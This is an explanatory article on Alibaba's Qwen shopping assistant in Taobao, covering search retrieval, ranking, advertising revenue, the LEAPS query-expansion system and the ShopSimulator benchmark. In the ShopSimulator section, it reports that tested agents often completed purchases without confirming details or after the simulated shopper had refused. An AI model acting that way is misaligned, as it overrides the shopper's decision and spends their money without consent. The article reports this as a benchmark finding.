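# Alibaba's Qwen shopping assistant in Taobao

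## Taobao, Qwen and how marketplace search works

The Qwen Shopping Assistant is an AI chat service inside Taobao, the main shopping app of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Shoppers in China write to it in ordinary sentences, and it finds products, compares them and places orders. Reuters first reported the plan on 10 May 2026, citing one person familiar with the decision (Yu and Hall, 2026, *Alibaba to integrate Qwen AI with Taobao, launch agentic shopping, source says*). Alibaba launched the service the next day and said it had also connected the Qwen app, a general chatbot separate from Taobao, to the entire catalogue of Taobao and its sister marketplace Tmall, which it put at over 4 billion products (Alibaba, 2026). Caixin Global's *Alibaba integrates Qwen AI with Taobao to improve shopping experience* (2026) gave the same figure that afternoon.

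### The marketplaces and the companies around them

Taobao is a marketplace where Alibaba runs the app and the search engine, and independent sellers, many of them small businesses, own most of the goods. Tmall is the part for brands and larger retailers, which run shopfronts there under their own names. Tmall listings also appear in Taobao's search results, so the distinction hardly matters to someone searching.

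The trade publication Inside Retail estimated that US$723 billion of goods were sold on Taobao in 2025 and another US$682 billion on Tmall. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) cites the research firm Analysys for the claim that Alibaba runs the world's largest retail commerce business by value of goods sold. In August 2026 Alibaba reported about 64 million members in 88VIP, the membership scheme for its highest-spending shoppers.

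Alipay handles the payment. It belongs to Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate in which Alibaba held 33% at the end of March 2026. Ant Group paid Alibaba RMB 3.3 billion in dividends over the preceding year. Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics business, delivers the parcels. It controls the key points of a worldwide delivery network, relies on partner firms for much of the rest, and also serves customers outside Alibaba. Modern Retail (2026) noted in March that with these parts a person could, in theory, find a product, buy it, pay for it and have it shipped within a single chat.

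### What the name Qwen covers

Strictly speaking, Qwen is a family of AI models. Alibaba Cloud (2026), the company's cloud computing arm, says the family debuted in 2023 and consists of language models and multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of text continues. With further training, it can answer questions and follow instructions.

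The Qwen app, which Alibaba launched in November 2025, is an all-purpose consumer assistant that runs on those models. Its uses include shopping, maps, travel and food delivery. The Qwen Shopping Assistant also runs on the models, but it is part of the Taobao app, where shoppers open it from the messages tab. News reports often use "Qwen" for any of the three, but user counts for the Qwen app don't measure how many people use the assistant in Taobao.

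A language model by itself only produces text, so it can't look up today's price or place an order. Developers solve this with tool calls. They give the model a list of functions, such as product search, with a description of each. To use one, the model writes a short structured request with the function's name and inputs, for example "product search, portable air conditioner, under 2,000 yuan". Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

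An agent is a model that works through a task in several such steps, choosing each call based on the last result. A shopping agent might search, open the details of five products, search again with different words because three of them are too loud, and then answer. Alibaba uses the word "skill" for a packaged platform function that the agent can call, such as tracking a parcel or requesting a refund.

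The agent depends on the data these calls return. Catalogues, prices and stock levels change constantly, as Modern Retail pointed out, and an agent with incomplete or inconsistent data can recommend the wrong item even when its answer is fluent.

### From typed keywords to a page of products

An agent that sells from a catalogue of billions of items needs a search engine, and Alibaba has published far more about Taobao's search engine than about the assistant. The engine was developed for very short queries. In *Embedding-based Product Retrieval in Taobao Search*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2021) found that Taobao queries contain fewer than three words on average. One example is 红色连衣裙 ("red dress"), which is two words in Chinese. Sellers write product titles as strings of keywords, with so little grammar that models designed to use context did worse on titles than a plain average over the words.

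Before anyone searches, the engine builds an inverted index, which, like the index at the back of a book, lists the products whose text contains each word. In the simplest version, a search for "red dress" fetches the lists for "red" and "dress" and keeps the products on both. Li and colleagues called this kind of exact matching a vital part of the system because it is reliable and engineers can control it.

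It also misses things. A listing for a "crimson gown" is on neither list. So Taobao added embedding-based retrieval, in which one neural network turns the query and the shopper's past clicks and purchases into a list of numbers, *q*, and another turns each product into a list of the same length, *p*. The score of a product is the inner product of the two:

*score = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_d p_d*

Training adjusts both networks so that products people clicked after searching get high scores. The engine then fetches the highest-scoring products, whatever words their sellers used.

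The embedding method gave looser control over search results. Li and colleagues reported a growing number of user complaints about bad results, which they could not fix one by one. They added a filter after the embedding method that kept only products that also passed exact-word checks, and it removed about 30% of the candidates. Much of their paper is about training the network to fetch fewer irrelevant products before filtering.

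Taobao has since added more methods. According to *LLMs as Sparse Retrievers* (2025), the engine runs word matching and embeddings alongside retrieval based on images, personal history and generative models. The paper also describes a newer method in which a language model gives each product a set of weighted search terms in advance. *PROSPER* (2026), the November 2026 version of the same paper, describes the same setup but no longer identifies the engine as Taobao's. Combining word matching with embeddings is common in the industry. *Retail Product Search* (2026), a paper on search at the American chain Target, lists Walmart and Taobao among the companies that have added embeddings to an inverted index.

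All of this is retrieval, the first stage of search, and it leaves far too many products to show. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Pre-ranking in Large-scale E-Commerce Searching System*, set out how Taobao narrows them down:

| Stage | Products in | Products out | How the engine chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | billions | hundreds of thousands | several methods run side by side and the engine merges their results |
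| Pre-ranking | hundreds of thousands | thousands | a light model compares lists of numbers, with the product's half computed beforehand |
| Ranking and re-ranking | thousands | tens | a heavier model weighs details of the shopper and the product together |

The search uses so many stages because time is limited. Pre-ranking has to score up to hundreds of times more products than ranking does in the same amount of time, so it uses a cruder model. A good product dropped at an early stage won't appear in the results, even if the last stage would have scored it highly.

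Ranking orders products partly by how well they match the search words and partly by how likely they are to sell. Zhang and colleagues test their ranking model on how often it places the product a shopper bought above the ones the shopper passed over. Zhan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TSGR*, write that clicks, purchases and sales value ultimately drive this kind of search.

It also contains advertisements. *Optimally Integrating Ad Auction into E-Commerce Platforms* (2020) notes that many shopping sites keep paid and unpaid results in separate blocks, whereas Taobao and Tmall mix them in one list, using what were then fairly rough rules. Sellers bid for keywords, and a paid result's position depends on the bid, the item's popularity and quality, and customers' ratings of the seller. Chinese regulations require the platform to limit the share of paid results on each page and distinguish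 them clearly from the rest.

A long results page has room for many advertisements. Gummadi (2024), in *Sponsored is the New Organic*, simulated 4,800 searches on Amazon in four countries and collected 2 million unpaid results and 638,000 paid ones. That is about 130 advertisements per search, or about a quarter of everything listed. Some products that ranked below 100th in the unpaid results appeared as advertisements above the top unpaid result. Taobao's mix may well differ, but its results pages are also long.

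### Why a full sentence can return nothing

Word matching works well for a search like "red dress" but poorly when shoppers say exactly what they want. *LEAPS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Taobao engineers, uses the example "quiet portable air conditioner". The main part of the request is "portable air conditioner", which any seller of such a machine will have written. But one seller may write "low noise" instead of "quiet", another may give a figure in decibels, and a third may not mention noise at all. If the search engine requires every word to match, it leaves out quiet machines whose sellers didn't write "quiet", and the shopper may get an empty page even though plenty are in stock.

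Each further condition makes this worse, so a more precise request can produce a worse result. Suppose, for illustration, that a shopper names five properties and sellers mention each one in 60% of the listings where it applies. If the omissions are independent, only about 8% of the suitable products (0.6⁵) will match on all five.

Embeddings don't depend on the exact word, but they help less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues found that even engines that combine embeddings with exact-word matching often return nothing when a request sets several strict conditions at once. Filters like the one Li and colleagues described are probably part of the reason, because they restore the exact-word test that the embedding method avoids.

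Negation is a separate problem. *Beyond Retrieval-Ranking* (2025) gives the example of a shopper who wants a 100-megapixel phone "but not Xiaomi". An index that treats this as a string of keywords will look for listings that contain "Xiaomi", the brand the shopper has ruled out.

People learn to work around these problems by cutting the request down to two or three safe words, then scrolling past products that are too expensive, the wrong colour or too loud. Wang and colleagues treat pages with no results and pages with too many as two forms of the same fault. But the overfull pages are commercially useful to Alibaba because they carry much of the advertising.

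### How Taobao earns from sellers

Most of what Alibaba earns from Taobao and Tmall is customer management revenue, the advertising fees and commissions that sellers pay to the platform. In the year to 31 March 2026, this came to RMB 343.9 billion (about US$50 billion), up 5% from the year before and equal to a third of the group's revenue. This is roughly 3.5 cents per dollar of goods sold, based on a loose estimate of sales by Inside Retail that covers a slightly different period.

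Alibaba earns part of the money from advertising, charging sellers for each click, for every thousand times an advertisement appears, or for a fixed period. The rest comes from fees on sales. On Tmall the commission is typically 0.1% to 5% of the price, depending on the type of product, and since September 2024 Alibaba has also charged a software service fee on completed transactions. The revenue table in its annual report combines advertising and commissions in one line, so it doesn't show how much of the RMB 343.9 billion comes from clicks.

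That matters for a chat assistant, which might show three or four products where the results page shows hundreds. In another made-up example, a seller of 2,000-yuan air conditioners pays a 2% commission and 2 yuan per click, and makes one sale for every 25 clicks. Each sale brings Alibaba 40 yuan in commission and 50 yuan in click fees. If the same shopper buys the same machine through a chat without advertisements, Alibaba gets only the 40 yuan commission.

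The loss might turn out smaller for several reasons. Many of Taobao's advertisements appear outside search, in the recommendation feed or at fixed places in the app, and a chat doesn't remove those. With fewer advertising places available, sellers may bid more for each. The chat may also lead to extra purchases, especially by people whose full-sentence searches used to return nothing. And Alibaba could sell places in the answers themselves, which is the riskiest option for shoppers. In most of the Amazon searches that Gummadi examined, the top paid results cost more and were of poorer quality than the top unpaid ones. Shoppers can scroll past paid results on a long page, but an answer with only three products gives them few alternatives.

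UK Investor Magazine's *Ahead of Google*, an opinion piece for investors from January 2026, argued that Alibaba was knowingly giving up advertising revenue from merchants to win back market share. This is an outsider's reading of Alibaba's motives, and the company has not announced such a policy. It would be expensive, since in the air conditioner example the chat would have to bring in two and a quarter times as many sales to make up for the missing clicks.

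## 2023 to 2025: Taobao search learns to handle full sentences

Alibaba's first chatbots dealt mainly with customer service. In 2015 the company introduced Ali Xiaomi, which answered enquiries and complaints. It later built Dian Xiaomi ("store assistant"), a version that merchants could adapt to their own shops. Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, describes both in *Merchants Deploy Alibaba's AI Customer-Service Chatbot*. *AliMe Assist*, a 2017 paper that calls Ali Xiaomi by its English name, reported that the bot received millions of questions a day and could address 85% of them.

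Much of Alibaba's customer service was still scripted in early 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a rule-based chatbot first sorted each question by type and passed on whatever it couldn't resolve. About 38,000 service workers handled the rest, following decision trees of standard replies and actions. Scripts work for returns and missing parcels, where the company knows the steps in advance, but not for helping someone choose a jacket. Alibaba added a language-model agent to customer service that year. In an August 2024 trial with 647 workers, the agent handled a small share of standard cases under human supervision. Those chats became shorter, and customers rated them substantially lower.

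### Taobao Wenwen

Taobao Wenwen, whose name means "asking", was a chatbot that helped shoppers choose products. *Alibaba’s Taobao Tests ChatGPT-Like Shopping Bot Taobao Wenwen* (Zhang, 2023) reported on 13 September 2023 that Taobao was testing it, and that users could apply to join by searching for its name in the app or using an invitation code. It ran on Qwen, which is called Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese. According to Alizila's *Alibaba Integrates LLM Tongyi Qianwen into Taobao to Refine E-commerce Searches*, the chatbot suggested more specific questions to shoppers with a vague idea and recommended products in text and short videos. It could also plan a trip or draft a post promoting a product.

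A 2026 KrASIA article, translated from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, instead places Wenwen around 2018 and groups it with after-sales bots that worked from a database of frequent questions. That description fits Ali Xiaomi much better. Alibaba's *Taobao and Tmall Upgrades Consumer Shopping Experience and Merchant Support Through AI* dates the beta launch to September 2023, as do the two reports from that month, and says shoppers used Wenwen to compare the pros and cons of similar products and to find the best offers during promotions.

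More than five million people had used it by the end of Double 11 that year, according to Alizila's *China’s E-Commerce Industry Embraces AI This Singles’ Day*. Taobao had more than 380 million users a day in 2024, so this was a small minority, and the rest kept typing keywords into the search box.

### The first language-model query rewriting

Taobao's search box has also used a language model since October 2023, though shoppers couldn't see it. *Large Language Model based Long-tail Query Rewriting in Taobao Search* (Peng, Wang et al., 2023) describes the system, called BEQUE. It does query rewriting, which means turning a shopper's wording into one or more queries that the search engine handles well.

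The BEQUE paper gives the example of a shopper who types "self-building blind box". A blind box is a sealed package, usually with a toy inside, whose contents the buyer discovers on opening it. Sellers call the kind that needs assembling a "DIY blind box", and an index that matches exact words may not connect the two phrases. BEQUE supplies the sellers' phrase as a second query. The engine searches its inverted index for both and passes the combined results to the ranking stages.

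Two phrases can mean the same thing but bring up quite different products, so the engineers had the model write several candidate rewrites for each query, ran them through an offline copy of Taobao's search engine, and scored the results. The first score was the share of products that fitted the original query, and the second was how many good products the rewrite added. For the third, the hit rate, they checked whether the original query and its rewrite together would have found products that people had bought elsewhere on Taobao, for instance after seeing them outside search. They then trained the model to prefer the rewrites with better scores.

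The model was a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A rival Chinese model, ChatGLM, did slightly better on all three scores before the final training, but copyright terms ruled it out.

Even a model of this size was too slow to run while a shopper waited, so BEQUE generated its rewrites in advance for known queries whose results were less than 70% relevant. It stored them in a table where the search engine could look them up almost instantly. The table covered 27% of page views in Taobao's main search.

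In a 14-day A/B test, which gave randomly chosen users different versions of the service, the new rewriter raised the value of goods sold through search by 0.40% overall compared with its predecessor, and by 2.96% for the queries it had rewritten. For queries that had previously returned few results, the number of transactions rose by 5.90%. These gains are modest, but Peng and colleagues measured purchases, which later work on Taobao's full-sentence search mostly didn't.

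The extra products were less likely to fit the query. With the old rewriter, 69.6% of the products found through a rewrite fitted the original query. With the version of BEQUE tuned to find the most additional products, 57.7% did, and for the hardest queries the share fell from 10.0% to 2.4%. The hit rate still rose from 12.95% to 17.27%, so the additional products included some that people wanted, but the later stages of the engine had to deal with the rest.

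A stored table also can't help much with full-sentence searches, because few people will ever describe the same jacket, budget and occasion in the same words, whereas thousands may search for a self-building blind box.

### A request for a linen blazer

Taobao AI Search accepts full sentences and has run on a system called LEAPS since August 2025. Wang and colleagues, the Taobao engineers who gave the example of an air conditioner search that returned nothing, say it serves hundreds of millions of users a month.

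LEAPS attaches one language model, the Query Expander, in front of Taobao's existing search engine and another, the Relevance Verifier, behind it. This avoided rebuilding the engine, which would have cost a great deal and might have worsened results for the short queries that Taobao had spent a decade optimising. LEAPS sends the engine ordinary queries and reads the results, so it needs no access to the index. Taobao can therefore keep changing the engine, as it did when Zhan and colleagues added a retrieval method in which a language model generates product identifiers.

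The paper's example is a shopper who wants a men's linen blazer for a beach wedding, priced between 500 and 800 yuan, not solid black and without large patterns. Listings usually include the price and material but often leave out the occasion, since a seller of linen blazers has no particular reason to write "beach wedding". The color and pattern conditions are exclusions, which a keyword index handles badly.

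The Query Expander turns the sentence into several short queries, such as "men's linen blazer", "casual summer suit jacket men", "light-coloured linen jacket men" and "beach wedding blazer men" (invented examples). None of them contains the whole request, but together they should bring up most of the jackets that could satisfy it, along with many that don't. On average, the Expander writes only about 20 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) and takes 190 milliseconds.

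The search engine then runs each query as if a person had typed it. It allots the same number of initial results to each query, and LEAPS merges the lists and removes duplicates. The merged list might contain a navy linen blazer at 650 yuan, a black one at 600, a floral one at 700 and a well-cut beige one at 1,200.

The Relevance Verifier compares each product with the shopper's original sentence and returns a yes or no with a very short reason. The navy blazer should pass and the other three should fail. Taobao shows shoppers the products that passed, in its usual two-column layout.

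This strictness could easily leave the page half empty, so if the Verifier rejects much of the first batch, the system fetches the next one and adds whatever passes, without waiting for the shopper to scroll. It also records which short queries produced the most suitable products and gives those queries more places in later batches.

All this takes longer than an ordinary search. Wang and colleagues argue that people who write out a detailed request will accept a slight delay for better results. To reduce the computing load, the system checks products in batches as the shopper scrolls, so it doesn't have to check hundreds of blazers the shopper never reaches.

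### Training the Query Expander

A general language model can shorten a sentence without special training, but it has not learned how Taobao's sellers write or how Taobao's search engine responds. The engineers trained the Expander on both in three stages.

In the first stage, the engineers took about 2 million good product titles and had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from another Chinese company, write a short, standard query for each. They then used the query and title to generate a sentence a shopper might have written. For example, a keyword-filled title for a men's linen jacket could yield the query "men's linen blazer" and then a request for "something smart but cool to wear to a wedding by the sea". Training on these pairs from sentence to query gives the model practice in translating everyday language into sellers' vocabulary. Real shoppers write differently from these artificial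 sentences, so the next two stages use real searches.

In the second stage, the Expander learns to leave conditions out. The engineers took about 200,000 queries from Taobao's search records and split each into a product and its conditions. They built a query from every combination of the conditions, including none, so five conditions gave 2⁵ = 32 queries. They ran each query through the search engine, and the Verifier calculated the share of returned products that satisfied the original, complete request. The four queries with the highest shares became the target answers for training.

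This explains why the Expander drops some conditions and keeps others. In the air conditioner example, "portable" helps define the product, and removing it would bring up the wrong kind of machine. But many sellers leave out the word "quiet", so a query without it may return plenty of quiet machines, which the Verifier can recognise afterwards. The condition still applies to the final results, but the engine doesn't have to match it.

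Because the engineers score each query separately at this stage, the model learns to write four good queries that are nearly the same. "Men's linen blazer" and "linen blazer for men" may both work well, but the second adds almost nothing to the first.

The third stage corrects this with reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries several answers and a score determines which ones become more likely in future. For each of about 50,000 requests, the Expander writes eight alternative sets of queries. LEAPS runs them all, and training favours the sets that score above the average of the eight. The January 2026 version of the paper compares three possible scores. The May 2026 version uses this one:

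*R = distinct relevant products / retrieval budget*

The retrieval budget is the number of places available for products that the engine fetches. An invented example with four queries and ten places for each, so a budget of 40, shows how the score works:

| | Four near-identical queries | Four different queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant products per query | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Relevant products in total, with repeats | 32 | 24 |
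| Distinct relevant products | 8 | 20 |
| R | 8/40 = 0.20 | 20/40 = 0.50 |

The four near-identical queries are individually more accurate, but they all return the same ten products. The different queries return more unsuitable products, but also two and a half times as many suitable ones.

If the engineers had divided by the number of distinct products found, training would have rewarded the model for repeating itself. The near-identical queries would have scored 8/10, or 0.80. The different queries, if only relevant products recurred among them, would have found 36 distinct products and scored 20/36, or about 0.56. Wang and colleagues describe this danger in the January version, where one of the three scores has the flaw and another avoids it by counting duplicates in the denominator.

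The training method also mattered. With GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, the Expander improved at first and then got much worse after about 125 steps. With GSPO, a related method, it kept improving until about step 230. The engineers attribute the decline under GRPO to errors that accumulate because it adjusts the model token by token, although the score applies only to the whole set of queries. GSPO adjusts the model at the level of the whole answer.

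### What the Relevance Verifier reads

The more widely the Expander searches, the more the results depend on the model that decides which products fit the query. Other teams at Taobao had already worked on this task, called relevance checking, for ordinary search. In *TaoSR1*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate that older models satisfied 80% to 90% of users' search needs. Most of the problems were in the rest, where queries required some reasoning. For the query "alternatives to Miu Miu", for example, an older model would often accept products from Miu Miu, the fashion brand the shopper wanted to replace.

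Some of the rules are specific to shopping. Taobao counts the more advanced Mate50 Pro as related when someone searches for a "Mate50" phone, but it counts the plain Mate50 as a mismatch when someone searches for the Pro. Dong and colleagues put such rules into the examples they used to train their model.

They also found that letting a model reason before it answered could make it less accurate. On a difficult test set, a language model trained to give only a grade was right 75.0% of the time, while one that first wrote out its reasoning was right 67.4% of the time. Small mistakes in early steps tended to carry through to the end. But when the reasoning model had five attempts, at least one was right in 81.7% of cases, so it was often able to find the right answer but had trouble doing so on the first try. Putting the grade before the explanation helped, and the team used further training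 to close the remaining gap.

The Verifier in LEAPS receives a product's title and attributes, along with text that software extracts from the listing's pictures. Much of the information in a Taobao listing is in these pictures, where sellers place size charts and descriptions of materials. The Verifier also receives selected customer reviews, the price, past sales, and information on the reputation of the shop and brand. In the blazer example, the word "linen" might appear only in an image of the fabric label, and a review might mention that the jacket was comfortable at an outdoor wedding in July.

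Wang and colleagues include sales and reputation because they want the Verifier to come close to a human evaluator's judgement. A person choosing a linen jacket would look at both, even though neither has any bearing on whether it is made of linen. A new listing without sales or reviews gives the Verifier less evidence, even when the product fits. The model also takes the shopper's location and past behaviour into account, so two people who write the same sentence may get different results.

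Each product requires about 1,500 tokens of input and 12 of output, and a judgement takes around 150 milliseconds. The training data consisted of about 800,000 pairs of queries and products that people had labelled.

On a separate test of 20,000 pairs, the Verifier did well on common queries and noticeably worse on rare ones. For common queries, the version built on Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted 89% of the suitable products, and about 94% of the products it accepted were suitable. For rare queries, those figures were 77% and 75%. A detailed request like the one for the blazer is probably closer to the rare queries.

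Larger models helped only a little. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters came within two points of the 14-billion-parameter version on the combined score for all queries. Tbstar, a language model that Taobao built from scratch for e-commerce, did about as well as the larger Qwen model, and the engineers called one version particularly effective.

### Offline results

To test the whole system before shoppers used it, Wang and colleagues report a measure called F1@20 in the May 2026 version of their paper. The "20" means that it looks only at the first 20 products. Precision (*P*) is the share of these that fit the request, and recall (*R*) is the share of the known suitable products that appear among them. F1 combines the two:

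*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and high precision can't make up for very low recall, or vice versa. A search with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.2 scores only about 0.33. Nobody can check a catalogue of billions of products by hand, so in practice the measured recall depends on which suitable products the testers know about.

LEAPS raised F1@20 from 0.60 to 0.81, and from 0.32 to 0.70 for requests with four or more conditions. The second result is the most relevant to a shopping assistant, because people are likely to give a chatbot the kind of requests the old engine handled worst. Errors are still common. If precision and recall were both 0.70, six of the first 20 blazers would be unsuitable.

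Neither half of the system helped much alone. The two scored 0.61 and 0.56 when tested separately, compared with 0.60 for the engine without either. A plausible explanation is that the Expander alone finds more suitable products but buries them among unsuitable ones, much as BEQUE did, while the Verifier alone can only remove products from a list that was already too short.

The January version used different measures, including a score that combines the share of relevant products that a query returns with the share that no other query in the set has found. The existing engine scored 0.415. An Expander trained to drop conditions, but without reinforcement learning, reached about 0.43, and one with reinforcement learning reached 0.555. Most of the improvement therefore came after the engineers also trained the model to make its queries different from one another.

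These last figures somewhat overstate the system's performance, because the engineers trained the best version to maximise the same score they used to test it. That score also depends on the Verifier's judgments of which products are relevant. If the Verifier wrongly labels a certain kind of jacket as linen, finding more of those jackets raises the Expander's score. Real shoppers' clicks provide a check that is independent of this score.

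### The A/B test of July 2025

Before the full launch, Alibaba tested LEAPS on users of Taobao AI Search. The two versions of the paper give different figures for this test. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result without LEAPS, then with it. The January version reports the share of searches with too few results; the table shows the share with enough results instead, to make the two versions easier to compare.

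| Measure | January 2026 version | May 2026 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Click-through rate | 9.39% → 10.93% | 9.4% → 11.9% |
| Clicks per session | no figure | 0.82 → 1.18 |
| Searches with enough relevant results | 75.1% → 83.0% | 77.0% → 91.4% |

The May version dates its test to July 2025. Both versions start from nearly the same click-through rate, but the improvement is 1.5 percentage points in one and 2.5 in the other. The engineers may have measured a different period or a later state of the system, or changed how they counted. The size of the improvement is therefore less certain than two decimal places suggest.

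The easiest change to interpret is the fall in searches that returned too few relevant products, the problem the Expander is meant to fix. In the May figures, their share fell by more than half, from 23.0% to 8.6%. These figures depend, though, on the threshold the engineers set for "too few" and on a judgement of which products are relevant.

Click-through is harder to interpret. It can rise because shoppers find more products that interest them, but also because the page shows fewer poor products and each remaining one gets a larger share of attention. Clicks per session help distinguish the two, and their rise from 0.82 to 1.18, or 44%, suggests that people did open more products. That isn't necessarily good, since someone who opens three blazers may be happy with the choice or may be checking whether any of them is linen.

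Most importantly, more clicks don't necessarily mean more purchases. BEQUE's 2023 test found a clear improvement for queries with few results, but sales across all searches rose by 0.40%. LEAPS's effect on sales may have been larger or smaller. Alibaba's own staff built the system, chose the measures and ran the test, and outsiders can't repeat it without access to Taobao's users. Random assignment makes it likely that LEAPS caused the extra clicks, but it can't show whether shoppers bought products they were happy to keep.

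### From one sentence to a conversation

Alibaba presented its improved search to the public at Double 11 in October 2025. Alibaba's *AI Powers Large-scale Applications at the World’s Largest Shopping Festival* (2025) says AI had raised the relevance of results for complex queries by 20 percentage points. It doesn't mention LEAPS or explain how the company measured relevance. Alibaba had also used AI to add context, such as seasonal styles and practical uses for household gadgets, to over two billion listings, so several changes probably contributed to the gain. Better listings help an exact-word search directly by supplying words the seller left out.

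The announcement gives an example that is harder than the blazer in one respect, because the request names no product. A parent writes that a two-and-a-half-year-old daughter doesn't like brushing her teeth, and asks what to buy. LEAPS can drop "quiet" from a request for an air conditioner because the request names the product, but here the system first has to come up with possible products, perhaps a toothbrush that plays music or strawberry toothpaste. The first stage of the Expander's training, which uses invented everyday sentences, may help with this. The second stage helps less because it removes conditions from a product that is already named.

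By then Taobao also had an AI shopping assistant that compared items and looked for the best deals. It appeared in the search results and on product pages. Alibaba published little about how it worked. This assistant was separate from the Qwen Shopping Assistant that followed in May 2026.

The published tests of LEAPS cover only single requests. They don't include follow-ups such as "the second one, but cheaper" from a shopper who has looked at the first blazers. To answer this follow-up, the system must remember the earlier sentence, identify the second product and change one condition while keeping the others. Another Alibaba team built a test for shopping over several turns, *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and found that even the best models had difficulty with it.

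It is also unknown whether the Qwen Shopping Assistant uses LEAPS. Alibaba credited the Qwen models and its transaction data when it launched the assistant, and no published source shows that LEAPS is involved. LEAPS would be a natural choice because it works with any search engine that accepts queries and returns products. But an agent can do some of the same work itself by searching again when the first results don't fit, although this takes more time and computing power than a Query Expander that replies in 20 tokens. Alibaba may well have combined the two approaches.

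## January 2026: how well AI agents shopped in a copy of Taobao

Wang and colleagues, a different Alibaba team from the LEAPS engineers, published ShopSimulator in January 2026. It covers steps that the LEAPS tests left out. The agent has to find out what a shopper wants, search, open listings, pick one product in the right size and colour, and press "buy now". The team tested fourteen language models from 2025, and the best one bought the right product in about a third of the tasks.

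### A shop with 24,000 products

The researchers took a snapshot of Taobao in June 2025 and began with the 50 million products the app displayed most often. They used these to build a catalogue of 1.3 million products and a smaller one of about 24,000. Searching the large catalogue took too much time and computing power, so all the published results come from the small one.

That makes candidates much easier to find than on the real Taobao, which has billions of listings. Choosing among them is still hard, because the researchers kept about 120 similar products in each of the narrowest categories.

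For each task, an annotator looked at one product's title, price and features and wrote a request a shopper might make for it, without copying the seller's keywords. Annotators then checked that no similar product met the whole request, so every task should have exactly one correct answer. There are 28,147 tasks, about 2,800 for testing and the rest for training.

In the simplest setting, the agent gets the whole request in one message. In one published run, the request is for genuine unisex badminton shoes that are wide-fit, cushioned and hard-wearing, in blue and white, size 40, for up to 550 yuan. The agent succeeds in five actions: it searches, opens a pair of Yonex shoes, selects the white and blue version, selects size 40, and buys them.

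When dialogue is turned on, a large Qwen model plays the shopper. It is told to start with a vague request, give details only when the agent asks, and refuse to buy until the agent has learned them all. The badminton player now starts by asking only for genuine shoes that are cushioned and durable.

The researchers can also move some of the wishes into a shopper profile, which lists details such as favourite brands, shoe size, usual spending and recent searches. Because real customers' data are private, a language model drafted the 4,726 profiles and people revised them. Dialogue and profiles can each be on or off, which gives four settings.

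### Partial credit

ShopSimulator separates a product's attributes, such as cushioning, from its options, such as colour and size, which the shopper selects on the product page. It scores each purchase in three ways. The loose score, which comes from an older test called WebShop, averages over everything the shopper wanted:

*loose = C × (attributes matched + options matched + P) / (attributes wanted + options wanted + 1)*

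*C* is 1 if the product is of the right kind and lower if it isn't. *P* is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The strict score multiplies the shares instead:

*strict = C × (attributes matched / attributes wanted) × (options matched / options wanted) × P*

Full success is 1 if everything matches and 0 if anything doesn't.

Suppose a shopper wants a jacket that is waterproof, hooded, lightweight and reflective, in blue, size L, for up to 400 yuan. The agent buys a waterproof, hooded, lightweight jacket in size L for 380 yuan, but it's green and has no reflective strips. Three of the four attributes and one of the two options match, and the price is within budget. The loose score is (3 + 1 + 1) / (4 + 2 + 1), or about 0.71. The strict score is 3/4 × 1/2, or 0.375, and the purchase doesn't count as a success.

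An agent can get a high loose score and still choose a jacket that the shopper sends back. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, averaged 59% on the loose score, 37% on the strict score and 33% on full success. It usually found the right kind of product but got some of the details wrong.

### The models of 2025

The table gives the full success rate, in percent, for six of the fourteen models.

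| Model | Whole request | Request and profile | Dialogue | Dialogue and profile | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 40.78 | 36.41 | 29.29 | 24.13 | 32.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.86 | 35.69 | 31.62 | 28.07 | 31.81 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.29 | 32.17 | 38.25 | 25.39 | 31.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.27 | 29.19 | 29.27 | 30.30 | 28.51 |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.96 | 26.81 | 24.29 | 23.60 | 25.66 |
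| Qwen3-8B | 14.13 | 17.24 | 6.48 | 13.63 | 12.87 |

GPT-5 had the best average, but it came first only in the two settings without dialogue. Its success rate fell by about two fifths from the simplest setting to the one with both dialogue and a profile. Wang and colleagues write that models consistently did worse in dialogue, but their figures show exceptions. Claude 4 Sonnet did better when it could talk to the shopper than when it was given the whole request up front, and DeepSeek-R1 did best in the setting where GPT-5 did worst.

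The paper reports a success rate of 29.10% and a strict score of 23.75% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in dialogue. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, because the average strict score can't be lower than the success rate when every full success earns a strict score of 1.

### Where the agents went wrong

The researchers read a few of Claude 4 Sonnet's failed runs, listed the types of error, and had GPT-5 sort the rest by type. When searching, the agent often left out a feature it already knew about, repeated nearly the same query, or abandoned a good result and started again. When opening products, it mostly erred by choosing ones that broke a firm condition. It also sometimes acted without asking for a detail it needed.

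In nearly 80% of the purchase errors, the agent had bought without confirming the details or after the shopper had refused. The test rules encouraged some of this. The agent was instructed to buy the most suitable product before the conversation ended, without checking again, even if the shopper still wasn't satisfied. It could take at most 30 actions, or 40 with dialogue, and would fail the task if it never bought anything. In a real shop, it could instead say that it hadn't found a suitable product.

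In about 56% of the profile errors, the agent ignored part of the shopper's profile, and in about 36% it overinterpreted the profile. For example, the badminton player's profile shows a strong liking for Yonex and Asics. An agent that ignores this may waste time on other brands, while one that treats it as a rule will skip a suitable pair from Victor. In most of the remaining cases, the agent confused a long-standing preference with what the shopper wanted that day.

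The simulated shopper could also cause a failure by adding a preference that wasn't in the original request or leaving out an important one. The researchers attribute less than 8% of failures to this.

### Training a small Qwen model

The same team also used ShopSimulator to train Qwen3-8B, the weakest model in the test. They first trained it to imitate 6,000 successful runs by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning, with the model making eight attempts at each task.

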